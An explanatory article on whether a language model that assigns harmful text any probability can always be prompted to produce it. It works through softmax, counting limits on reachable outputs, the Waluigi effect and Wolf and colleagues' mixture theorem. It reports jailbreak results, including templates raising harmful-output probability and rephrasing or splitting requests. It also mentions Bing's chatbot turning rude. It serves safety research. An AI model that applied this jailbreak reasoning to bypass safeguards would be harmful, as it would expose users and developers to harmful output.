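# Whether a language model that gives harmful text any probability can always be prompted to produce it

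## What does it mean for a model to give harmful text a positive probability?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. However, users keep finding inputs that lead a model to write what its developers trained it to refuse, and researchers disagree about whether better training could end this or whether the weakness is inherent in the models' design.

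One argument concludes that the design of language models makes it always possible to prompt them to produce harmful text. A language model gives almost every text a probability above zero, including harmful text. Training makes harmful text less probable but not impossible, so, the argument goes, some prompt must exist that makes it probable again. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into a theorem about models that meet certain assumptions in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Judging the argument requires knowing what these probabilities are and where they come from.

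### Tokens and scores

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most tokens in English are whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), shows a German title whose 12 words break into 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. For example, after "So long and thanks for", the textbook's illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

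The model does not compute these numbers directly. Its neural network first produces a score for each token, known as a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For scores u₁ to u_V over a vocabulary of V tokens,

p(token i) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(u_V)).

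A chapter of the same textbook, *Large Language Models*, works through this calculation for a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The exponentials of these scores are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. Dividing 3.32 by 7.49 gives the 0.44 for "all".

The exponential of a real number is never zero, so softmax never gives a word a probability of zero, as *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) notes in passing. Suppose the toy vocabulary had a fifth token with a score 20 below that of "all". Its probability would be exp(−20), or about two billionths, of the probability of "all". Ignoring rounding inside the computer, its probability would be exactly zero only if the network gave it a score of minus infinity, which a network with finite weights and ordinary arithmetic does not do.

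Engineers once had to build this property in deliberately. Older language models estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in a body of text, so a sequence that never occurred there got a probability of zero. This caused problems in speech recognition, where the recogniser multiplies the probability of a sentence by a measure of how well the sentence fits the sound. A zero rules the sentence out however clearly the speaker pronounced it. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, a thesis from 1996, gives this as the reason for "smoothing", the practice of shifting a little probability onto sequences that don't appear in the text. Neural models get the same effect automatically from softmax.

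### From one token to a whole text

The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier tokens. After "all" is added to the example sentence, Jurafsky and Martin's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The last factor is the probability that the text stops there. Every factor is above zero, so the probability of any finite text is too.

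"Any text whatever" includes texts that the model could not have learned. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an example in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, always encodes the letters "the" as one token. The vocabulary also allows the spelling "t" plus "he", but the tokenizer never produces it, so it never appears in any amount of training data. The model still gives it a positive probability. That probability is positive because of softmax, and by itself it is not evidence that the model has learned a tendency to write the text. Vieira and colleagues removed the unwanted spellings with a rule that sets their probability to exactly zero. They could do this because a program can check a spelling by decoding the tokens into letters, encoding them again and seeing whether the same tokens come back, but there is no such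 test for harmfulness.

Any particular long text is very improbable, whether or not it is harmful. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, even if it is an ordinary soup recipe. Safety therefore depends on the total probability of all the texts that count as harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines such a total for a fixed prompt and length by adding up the probabilities of every continuation of that length that a judge labels harmful. This sum is usually what people should mean by the probability that a model "produces harmful text".

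### Prompts and decoding

All of these probabilities depend on the text that comes first. The prompt is the text a model receives before it writes. Developers often put hidden instructions at the start, but for questions of misuse, the part that matters is the text an adversary can choose. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" becomes a likely token, and after "Charles", "Darwin" does. The prompt changes these probabilities without changing the network's weights. It can even seem to teach the model, since a few worked examples will often get it to continue in the same way, an effect known as in-context learning.

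The decoding method, which picks each token using the model's probabilities, affects whether text with a positive probability can be produced. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. It is deterministic, so repeating a prompt always produces the same text, even if other texts have positive probability. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability, so any token with a positive probability can appear, though improbable ones rarely do.

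Developers seldom use plain random sampling, because the many rare tokens together have enough probability to produce an occasional bizarre sentence. They can make rare tokens less likely by dividing all scores by a temperature below one before applying softmax. At a temperature of one half, the gap of 20 in the earlier example becomes 40, and the ratio falls from two billionths to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is still not zero. They can also use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together pass some threshold, and gives every other token a probability of zero at that step.

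The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero, and it can differ between the network and the finished system. The network's support includes every text. Greedy decoding reduces the system's support to one text per prompt, while top-p sampling gives a support between these two extremes. The argument about harmful text normally starts from the network's distribution.

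A model's refusal is weak evidence that harmful replies are improbable, let alone that they have zero probability. Kapoor and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to four small open models, and none gave a harmful reply under greedy decoding. They then estimated the total probability of harmful continuations of the same requests. The estimate was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.211, about one in five, for Mistral-7B. These figures are rough because the method followed only the most likely branches for a few tokens and relied on another language model for labelling. However, the estimates did correlate with how often separately sampled replies were harmful, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

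### What safety training changes

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers train the network on billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This text includes insults, false claims and dangerous instructions, and Wolf and colleagues note that it contains enough of them for the model to reproduce the behaviour.

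Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make harmful output less likely. One form trains the model to imitate example replies, such as Jurafsky and Martin's example of a refusal to help obtain someone's social security number. Another form uses pairs of replies to the same request, one of which a human or another model preferred, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable. Both forms change the network's scores without removing any token from the vocabulary or reducing any text's probability to zero.

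Safety fine-tuning lowers the prior probability of a behaviour, meaning the probability that the model shows the behaviour with no prompt or with an ordinary one. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model produce what it learned to refuse. Safety fine-tuning can therefore make harmful replies to ordinary requests very rare while jailbreaks continue to work.

### Four claims that sound alike

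Much of the confusion about the argument comes from treating four different claims as one. Let H be the set of harmful texts of a given kind, and let P(H | x) be the total probability the model gives those texts after prompt x.

1. Positivity: for an ordinary prompt x₀, P(H | x₀) is above zero.
2. Repeated sampling: someone who keeps drawing replies to x₀ will sooner or later get a text in H.
3. Existence: there is some prompt x for which P(H | x) is high, say above one half.
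4. Findability: a person with limited time, queries and knowledge can find such a prompt.

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the model gives every finite text, including harmful text, a positive probability. If the system samples independently from the full distribution, repeating a prompt will eventually produce the harmful text. The average number of samples needed is one divided by the text's probability, which can be too many to draw in practice. Under greedy decoding, repeating the prompt doesn't help because the reply is the same each time.

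Positivity and repeated sampling both concern a single prompt. Existence is the claim that however small the probability of the harmful text is at x₀, it is large at some other prompt. The dispute is about the step from positivity to existence. Softmax keeps the probability above zero at every prompt but doesn't determine how large it gets at any of them, so the step needs a further premise about how the model responds to prompts. Wolf and colleagues supply one by treating the model as a mixture with an ill-behaved component that a prompt can make dominant, and they say their result holds "within the limits of this framework". They draw the sweeping conclusion that training which weakens an undesired behaviour without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts, and this is easy to repeat without the condition it depends on.

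Experiments can show that jailbreaks exist in particular cases. Kapoor and colleagues tried 18 known jailbreak templates on their four models and took the highest probability of harmful output that any template reached. The probability rose from 0.004 to 0.907 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.002 to 0.144 for Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts can clearly raise the probability a lot, but these two models started nearly level and ended far apart, so the starting probability was a poor guide to how much these prompts would raise it. No number of successful jailbreaks would show that every model must have one for every harmful text, as the argument requires.

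Findability is about whether an attacker can locate the prompt. A proof that a prompt exists may leave it so hard to find that it would do little damage in practice, or the proof may also show how to find it. Wolf and colleagues define a model as vulnerable if a suitable prompt exists, but their proof also describes how to construct one. An attacker who finds a jailbreak has shown, without any theorem, that one exists for that model and that request.

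Whether a positive probability of harmful text guarantees a prompt that makes it likely matters because adversaries choose their prompts deliberately. Suppose a developer finds that one in a million replies to ordinary requests is harmful. That rate is reassuring about ordinary users. But if there were always a prompt that raised it to nine in ten, an adversary could search for that prompt. Training that only makes harm rarer would then always leave such a prompt, and more training of the same kind would at best make it harder to find.

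According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, attacks meant to elicit harmful output have become more difficult, but users can still sometimes obtain it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. This is consistent with jailbreaks being unavoidable, but also with safety training being unfinished. The report recommends layering several safeguards. If any positive probability of harmful text guarantees that some prompt can produce it, a developer who wants protection against a determined adversary has to look outside the model's own training. Otherwise, better training could in principle be enough.

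## Does a positive probability by itself guarantee such a prompt?

A positive probability does not guarantee such a prompt, because a model can give a harmful text a positive probability after every prompt without any prompt making that text likely. The laws of probability guarantee only that some prompt makes the text at least as likely as it is on average across prompts.

### What averaging guarantees

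Suppose a developer logs every prompt that users send and estimates how often the replies are harmful. Write q(x) for the share of the traffic made up of prompt x, and P(H | x), as before, for the total probability of harmful texts after x. The overall probability of harm is the average

p = Σ q(x) · P(H | x),

summed over all prompts. The terms cannot all lie below their own average, so at least one prompt has P(H | x) ≥ p. This holds for every model, however it works inside.

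The guarantee is weak. If p is one in a million, it means only that some prompt produces harm at least once in a million replies on average, which is too rare to be useful to an adversary. Two models can also have the same average probability of harm when only one of them has a jailbreak. For example, given a million equally common prompts, a model without a jailbreak might produce harm with a probability of one in a million on each prompt, while a model with one produces it nearly every time on a single prompt and almost never on the rest.

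The average p limits how common jailbreaks are in the traffic. Prompts that lead to harmful text at least half the time can make up at most 2p of the traffic, since otherwise they alone would push the average above p. But an adversary can send a prompt that no ordinary user has typed. Such a prompt has a q(x) of zero and adds nothing to p, so a jailbreak can exist even when the average is low, though a positive average doesn't guarantee one.

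### Two models without a jailbreak

Wolf and colleagues claim in their paper's abstract that prompts exist that can trigger any behaviour with a finite probability. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in *rohinmshah's shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, that this "clearly can't be true in full generality". Two toy models in the discussion that followed show why.

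One participant imagined a model that ignores its prompt. For each sentence, it draws from a bad distribution with some fixed probability, say 10%, and from a good one otherwise. The probability of a bad sentence is then 10% after every prompt, even a long one full of bad sentences. The averaging argument gives the exact answer here, because every prompt reaches the average and none exceeds it.

A real network would behave this way if every weight in its last layer were zero. All tokens would get a score of zero, and softmax would give each of the V tokens a probability of 1/V whatever the prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, mention the all-zero network as an extreme case in which prompting cannot help.

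Shah's own example has three possible outputs, of which only "C" is bad:

| Prompt | "A" | "B" | "C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| anything else | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

An adversary does best by sending an empty prompt, which yields "C" with probability 0.2. After any other prompt, the probability is zero. Softmax would not produce the exact zeros in the table, but the result doesn't depend on them. If "C" instead had a probability of one in a billion after every non-empty prompt, it would be possible after every prompt, but its probability would still never exceed 0.2.

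Shah first offered this model as a counterexample to the theorem. Another commenter pointed out that the theorem requires the model to have a component that behaves badly after every prompt, which Shah's model lacks, and Shah agreed. The example therefore refutes the claim that any positive probability is enough, but it does not refute the theorem.

Neither toy model would be useful as a chatbot. A useful model has to respond to its prompt, but its probability of writing something harmful doesn't have to depend on the prompt. For example, a model could answer harmless questions well and still have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of writing something harmful in each reply. Users could choose the topic but couldn't change that chance. The definition of a language model allows this, but whether any training method could produce such a model is a separate question.

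### More texts than prompts

Another limit applies to every model. For any given prompt, the probabilities of all continuations of exactly T tokens add up to at most one, so at most one of those continuations can be more likely than not.

With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^k prompts of exactly k tokens. Adding all the shorter ones gives 1 + V + … + V^k, which is less than 2V^k. There are V^T texts of length T. The share of these texts that some prompt of up to k tokens can make more likely than not is therefore at most

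2V^k / V^T = 2 / V^(T−k).

For a vocabulary of 50,000, prompts of up to 10 tokens and texts of 12 tokens, this comes to 2 / 50,000², or less than one in a billion. The share is small even with a threshold of 1%. At most 100 texts can each have a probability of 1% or more after the same prompt, so the share of texts that reach 1% after some prompt is below one in ten million.

Yu and colleagues prove a version of this limit for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Their result covers prompts up to some fixed fraction of the answer's length, such as half. For any probability threshold, once the answer length is large enough, there is always some answer of that length whose probability no such prompt can raise above the threshold.

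The argument also applies to soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that a researcher feeds directly into the network in place of tokens. Someone with only a text box cannot use soft prompts, but the vectors can take values that no token has, so soft prompts reach at least as many outputs as text does. If computers stored numbers exactly, there would be infinitely many soft prompts. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, a proof from 2025, deals with this by covering the space of soft prompts with balls so small that the outputs barely differ within each one. The number of clearly different outputs therefore cannot exceed the number of balls.

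Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use a similar count and then test it. They ask which texts are reachable under greedy decoding, meaning that some prompt makes the model write exactly that text. If some prompt gave a text a probability above one half, each of its tokens would also have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding would pick them all. No prompt can therefore give an unreachable text more than a one-half chance of appearing under random sampling.

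For the test, they froze small open models of up to 3 billion parameters and adjusted between one and five soft-prompt vectors to try to make the model reproduce a target text. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply, and this length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The simplest form of their theory gave a growth rate about 8 to 20 times the measured one, which is consistent with a loose upper limit. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) had earlier found the same proportionality, with roughly 16 to 25 bits of controlled input needed for each bit of controlled output. A failed search doesn't prove that no soft prompt would have worked, so these models may be able to reproduce somewhat longer texts than the test showed.

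All of these limits weaken as prompts get longer. Once prompts may be as long as the text, there are as many prompts as texts, so counting alone can no longer show that some texts are unreachable. Meyer and colleagues prove that a transformer reaches only finitely many texts even with prompts of unlimited length, but they need the stronger assumption that the network cannot distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution.

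### Why the counting limit protects so little

These tiny fractions should not reassure a developer, because nearly all strings of 12 tokens are gibberish. In the example above there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ such strings, and the limit allows about 10⁴⁷ of them to be reachable. If about 100 tokens could sensibly come next at each step, there would be 100¹², or 10²⁴, sensible texts of that length, far fewer than the limit allows. Consistent with this, Meyer and colleagues found that passages from books stayed reachable at greater lengths than random strings of tokens did, probably because natural text has structure that the model can use.

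A more basic reason is that safety depends on the total probability of all harmful texts, while the counting limit applies only to each text individually and does not limit the total. Instructions for something dangerous can take an enormous number of forms. If a prompt gave each of a billion harmful replies a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, each would be far below one half, but the model would still give a harmful reply nine times in ten.

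The limit almost disappears when we count behaviours instead of texts. If all texts are sorted into a million behaviours that don't overlap, each prompt can still make at most one behaviour more likely than not, but there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts, far more than the number of behaviours. Researchers who test models distinguish between these two kinds of target. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), for instance, scores attempts to elicit specific harmful strings separately from attempts to elicit open-ended harmful behaviours.

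### Tokens that can never come first

Counting shows that unreachable texts exist but doesn't identify any. Some models with an ordinary softmax provide a concrete counterexample, because their last layer rules out particular tokens.

The network condenses the text so far into a vector h of D numbers. Each token also has a vector of D numbers, and its score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. D is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size. This mismatch is known as the softmax bottleneck, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes it as partly limiting what models can express in practice.

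In a toy vocabulary of four tokens with D = 2, each token is a point on a plane. Suppose three of them are at the corners of a triangle and the fourth is exactly at its centre. The central vector is the average of the other three, so for any h its score is the average of their scores. An average cannot exceed the largest of its numbers, so the central token never has the highest score alone. Its probability is also at most the average of the other three probabilities, because the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. Since the four probabilities sum to 1, no prompt of any length can raise the central token's probability above 25%, even though it is positive after every prompt.

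Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) prove the general version in *Stolen Probability*. If a token's vector lies inside the convex hull of all the token vectors (the smallest shape without dents that contains them), some other token always scores higher. The token's probability is therefore always below one half, and so is the probability of any text that contains it, because a text is at most as probable as each of its tokens.

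Demeter and colleagues looked for the effect in small models trained on Wikipedia text. In a model with 50 dimensions, they recorded the highest probability each interior word reached anywhere in the training text. The top 500 of these maxima averaged 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the corresponding words outside the interior. Interior words had less of a disadvantage in models with more dimensions, and in another design with 200 dimensions they averaged 40%. The researchers identified interior words with an approximate method because exact methods were too slow.

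Larger models rarely have the problem. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that, for each token, either finds a vector h that gives the token the highest score or proves that none exists. The test also handles the constant that some models add to each token's score. They applied it to 150 public models and found barred tokens in 13, all of them translation systems. None of the 7 language models, which included GPT-2, had any. Most of the barred tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were stems of real words. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found no barred words in two more transformer language models.

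Such tokens are rare partly because a model needs only a few dimensions to be able to make any token the top choice. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two are enough in principle, whatever the size of the vocabulary, because the token vectors can all be placed around a circle, where none of them lies inside the shape formed by the others. However, Grivas and colleagues caution that a token that passes their test may still be hard to produce if the rest of the network seldom or never generates the h it needs.

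Barring tokens would be a poor safety measure even if developers could bar any token they chose. Dangerous instructions use mostly the same words as harmless ones, and if a word's usual token is barred, the model can often still spell the word with smaller tokens.

### Prompts that already contain the text

An adversary can always write a prompt longer than the harmful text they want, most simply by including the text and asking the model to repeat it. If the model does so, then there is a prompt that makes the text likely, but the adversary gains nothing because they already had the text.

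Even asking a model to repeat the text does not always work. In an example from *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024), Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, declined to repeat a passage of violent threats. Copying can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes "glitch" tokens, which are in the vocabulary but hardly occur in the training data. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models asked to repeat one often leave it out. This happens because the models had too little training on these tokens, not because of the geometry of the last layer.

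Godey and Artzi tried to teach small models an artificial language in which every sequence is one symbol repeated. With a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, the model failed to learn the language at every learning rate they tried, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times in training. Meyer and colleagues fine-tuned models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy was close to 100% on short strings and collapsed beyond a length that varied by model. They take this as a sign that no prompt can produce most longer strings, but the experiment shows only that the copying prompt failed, and another prompt might have worked.

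Still, chatbots easily copy short, ordinary passages, so a claim that some prompt can elicit a text means little unless it excludes prompts that contain the text. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) offers one way to do this in its test for memorisation. It counts a text as memorised only if the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly is shorter than the text, which rules out any prompt that quotes the whole text.

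Prompt length is a less reliable guide for harmful behaviour. A short prompt can contain the harmful text in compressed form, so that the model only decodes what the adversary supplied. A long prompt may contain nothing dangerous and still lead the model to write something that is. For dangerous instructions, the test is whether the reply contains harmful information that was not in the prompt. Insults or threats may be harmful simply because the model says them, for example under a company's name, so even one copied from the prompt could count.

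The definition must also specify what the reply has to contain. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reprints the judging rules of HarmBench, a standard test of harmful behaviour. These rules exclude replies that discuss a behaviour without exhibiting it, as well as vague or very short instances of it. Without such rules, a refusal that quoted the request could be counted as a success.

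### What the argument still needs

The missing premise concerns how the prompt changes the probability of harm. It would be enough if an adversary could always find another sentence that at least doubles the odds of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). If the odds start at one in a million, 20 such sentences multiply them by at least 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, which makes harm more likely than not. If the starting odds were a thousand times lower, the adversary would need at most ten more sentences, so the starting probability hardly matters.

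The odds of the harmful text can stay low even if every added sentence raises them. If the first sentence multiplies the odds by 1½, the next by 1¼, the next by 1⅛ and so on, the odds keep rising but never reach two and a half times their starting value. In the model that ignores its prompt, added sentences don't change the odds at all. In Shah's example, any addition to the empty prompt makes "C" less likely.

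Yu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that prompts have unlimited influence. They prove that if the answer is much longer than the prompt, adding the prompt barely changes the average log-probability per token. But even a small average change can greatly affect the probability of the whole text. For example, an average gain of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens multiplies that probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A prompt that affects only the opening of a reply may also determine whether the model refuses.

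Real models respond to their prompts, but only to a limited extent. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that short prompts could often make a chosen token the most likely next one, but they failed for more than half of the targets when these were sampled evenly from the most likely token to the least likely. Under Wolf and colleagues' mixture assumption, the prompt's influence keeps accumulating because each added sentence can count as further evidence for the ill-behaved component.

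## How does the best-known theorem turn a small prior into a prompt?

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a blend of two writers, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. The ill-behaved writer may start with a tiny share of the blend, but each sentence in the prompt that sounds like this writer multiplies the odds that this writer is producing the text. A few such sentences can therefore outweigh the small starting share.

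### A model as a blend of authors

The idea of a model as a blend of authors is older than the theorem. Training text comes from millions of people who disagree, but a single document usually has one author with one outlook. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to infer from the words so far what sort of author wrote it. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models do this to some extent, and illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia.

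Three types of author write the encyclopedia in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author, with no label showing the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the proportions in the training data.

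The network had also learned to represent the author's type, though nobody had labelled it. A simple classifier could identify the type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

Real text is much messier, and Andreas notes that real models infer an author's outlook less cleanly. But Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues found something similar in real product reviews. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

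In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe chatbots similarly. They say models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The argument about harmful text depends on whether the other characters remain available.

### Why bad conduct is stronger evidence than good conduct

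In the encyclopedia, some statements reveal much more about the author than others. Suppose the A and B sets are equally large and share no statements. A single B statement proves that the author is not A-type. An A statement only doubles the odds that the author is A-type rather than O-type, because O-type authors write A statements half the time. Ten A statements in a row multiply those odds by 1,024, but one B statement then reduces them to zero.

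*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023), a LessWrong post, applied this reasoning to chatbots. Nardo calls a well-behaved character a "luigi" and its badly behaved opposite a "waluigi", after two Nintendo characters. For example, suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to hate croissants. The conversation that follows fits a luigi who really hates them, but it also fits a waluigi who is only pretending to. Praising croissants would rule out the luigi at once, but no remark could rule out the waluigi as quickly, because a waluigi says whatever a luigi would say.

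Nardo links this to the asymmetry of KL divergence. The KL divergence from one distribution to another is the average log-ratio of the probabilities they give to text from the first. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Suppose a luigi outputs the letter B once in a thousand times and A otherwise, while a waluigi outputs each letter half the time. On average, a letter from the waluigi then gives 2.76 nats of evidence for the waluigi, about four times the 0.69 nats that a letter from the luigi gives for the luigi.

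Nardo's post also claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit, which Nardo calls the Waluigi effect. One reason Nardo gives is that rules often appear in text near examples of someone breaking them. Another is that once a character has been described in detail, its opposite takes little extra description. The post also claims that a long enough conversation will eventually turn the chatbot into a waluigi. The evidence for this second claim was anecdotal, mainly reports of Microsoft's Bing chatbot becoming rude and never returning to politeness.

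A commenter pointed out a mistake in the second claim. If the luigi always outputs A, the waluigi outputs A or B equally often, and both start with equal weight, then every A doubles the odds of the luigi. The chance of ever seeing a B is therefore only one half. Other commenters replied that a real model can use only a limited amount of text, so evidence for the luigi cannot build up forever. Nardo eventually agreed that the change is not inevitable. The theorem avoids this dispute because the adversary puts the incriminating text in the prompt, so the model does not need to change by itself.

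### Scoring behaviour

Wolf and colleagues released their paper in April 2023 and presented a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence s a score B(s) for each behaviour, such as helpfulness or politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. In their illustration, "I kindly suggest that you stop trying to quit smoking" scores well for politeness but badly for helpfulness, and a rude order to see a doctor at once has the opposite scores. The framework assumes that a perfect judge has supplied the scores.

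The behaviour expectation of a model P after a prompt s, written B_P(s), is the average score of the next sentence. If harmless sentences score +1, harmful ones score −1, and a share p of sentences are harmful, the behaviour expectation is 1 − 2p. A model that writes one harmful sentence in a million has an expectation of 0.999998. An expectation of −0.9 means that 95% of sentences are harmful.

The authors can then define what it means for prompting to defeat a model's training. Let γ (gamma) be a negative score no lower than −1. A model is γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every ε (epsilon) above zero, there is a prompt s for which

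B_P(s) < γ + ε.

The theorem shows that a prompt exists that brings the average score down to γ or as close to it as anyone likes. It concerns a kind of behaviour, so it does not conflict with the counting limits, which apply to individual texts.

### Splitting the model into two components

The framework writes the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α (alpha) is the prior weight of P₋. Wolf and colleagues motivate this with the training data, which come from sources such as GitHub, Reddit and Wikipedia. Each source has its own distribution of text, and some contain bad behaviour. Grouping the badly behaved sources together gives P₋, and the rest give P₊.

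The prior weight α can differ from the model's overall probability of producing harmful text. Suppose α is one in a billion and P₋ nearly always produces harmful text. If P₊ never does, the overall probability is also about one in a billion. But if P₊ produces harmful text one time in a million, the overall probability is about one in a million. Measuring how often a model produces harmful text on ordinary requests therefore doesn't reveal α.

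The mixture applies to whole texts, including the prompt, as if a single draw at the start selected the component that generates everything that follows. The prompt-ignoring model discussed earlier instead makes a new draw for every sentence. With a single draw, the earlier sentences are evidence about which component will generate the later ones, and an adversary can exploit this.

Any distribution can be split into two components in many ways, so the formula alone assumes almost nothing. The theorem gets its force from two conditions on the components:

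- P₋ must stay ill-behaved. Its behaviour expectation must be at most γ after every possible prompt.
- P₋ must stay distinguishable from P₊. Suppose P₋ writes any number of sentences and then one more. On average, the last sentence must give more than β (beta) nats of evidence that P₋ rather than P₊ wrote it.

In symbols, the second condition is that for every n from zero upwards,

E[KL(P₋(· | s) ‖ P₊(· | s))] > β,

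where E is the average over texts s of n sentences written by P₋. At β = 5, a typical sentence from P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by e⁵, or about 148. At β = 20 the factor is about 485 million. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that β could lie anywhere between these two values.

The April 2023 version required the components to differ by β after every possible prompt, including prompts that P₋ would almost never generate. The revised condition is easier to satisfy because it averages over text sampled from P₋. Whether real models satisfy even the revised condition is disputed.

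### How the prompt shifts the weight

To continue a prompt s, a language model uses the probability of the whole text divided by the probability of the prompt. Applying this to the mixture gives another mixture of the same two components, but with new weights. The weight of P₋ after the prompt is

w(s) = αP₋(s) / (αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is simpler in terms of odds:

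w(s) / (1 − w(s)) = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

The odds of P₋ over P₊ after the prompt are the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the prompt's probability under P₋ divided by its probability under P₊. The ratio is very large for a prompt that P₋ would often generate and P₊ almost never would.

The next step is to show that a prompt with a large enough ratio exists. The ratio for a text of n sentences is a product with one factor per sentence, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per sentence. If P₋ writes the text, each term averages more than β, and the sum therefore averages more than βn. By the same averaging argument as before, at least one text of n sentences has a log-ratio above βn. For this text,

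P₋(s) / P₊(s) > e^(βn).

The adversary uses this text as the prompt. After it, the odds of P₋ exceed αe^(βn) / (1 − α), which grows exponentially with the number of sentences, n. For any α above zero, however small, the odds eventually pass any chosen level.

With this weight w on P₋, the model's average score after the prompt is w times the score of P₋ plus (1 − w) times the score of P₊. Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the two components' scores differ by at most 2, and the model's score is within 2(1 − w) of the score of P₋. For the chosen prompt, this gap is less than 2e^(−βn) / α. P₋ scores at most γ after every prompt, so the model's score is below γ + ε whenever the gap is smaller than ε.

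Solving for n gives the length of the prompt. Theorem 1 of Wolf and colleagues states that if a model is a mixture with α above zero that satisfies both conditions, then it is γ-prompt-misalignable with a prompt of

n = (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences, using natural logarithms. The term log(1/α) is the evidence needed to overcome the small prior weight, and log(1/ε) is the extra evidence needed to bring the model's behaviour close to that of P₋. The constant is slightly generous, since the steps above need only log 2.

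### A worked example

If the prior weight α is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) and ε = 0.01, the three logarithms are about 20.7, 4.6 and 1.4, which add up to 26.7 nats. At β = 5, the prompt must contain 26.7 / 5, or 5.3, sentences, which rounds up to 6. At β = 20, the result is 1.3, which rounds up to 2.

The table shows how the balance shifts at β = 5 if every sentence gives exactly 5 nats of evidence.

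| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the ill-behaved component | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000001% |
| 1 | 0.00000015 | 0.000015% |
| 2 | 0.000022 | 0.0022% |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 5 | 72 | 98.6% |
| 6 | 10,700 | 99.99% |

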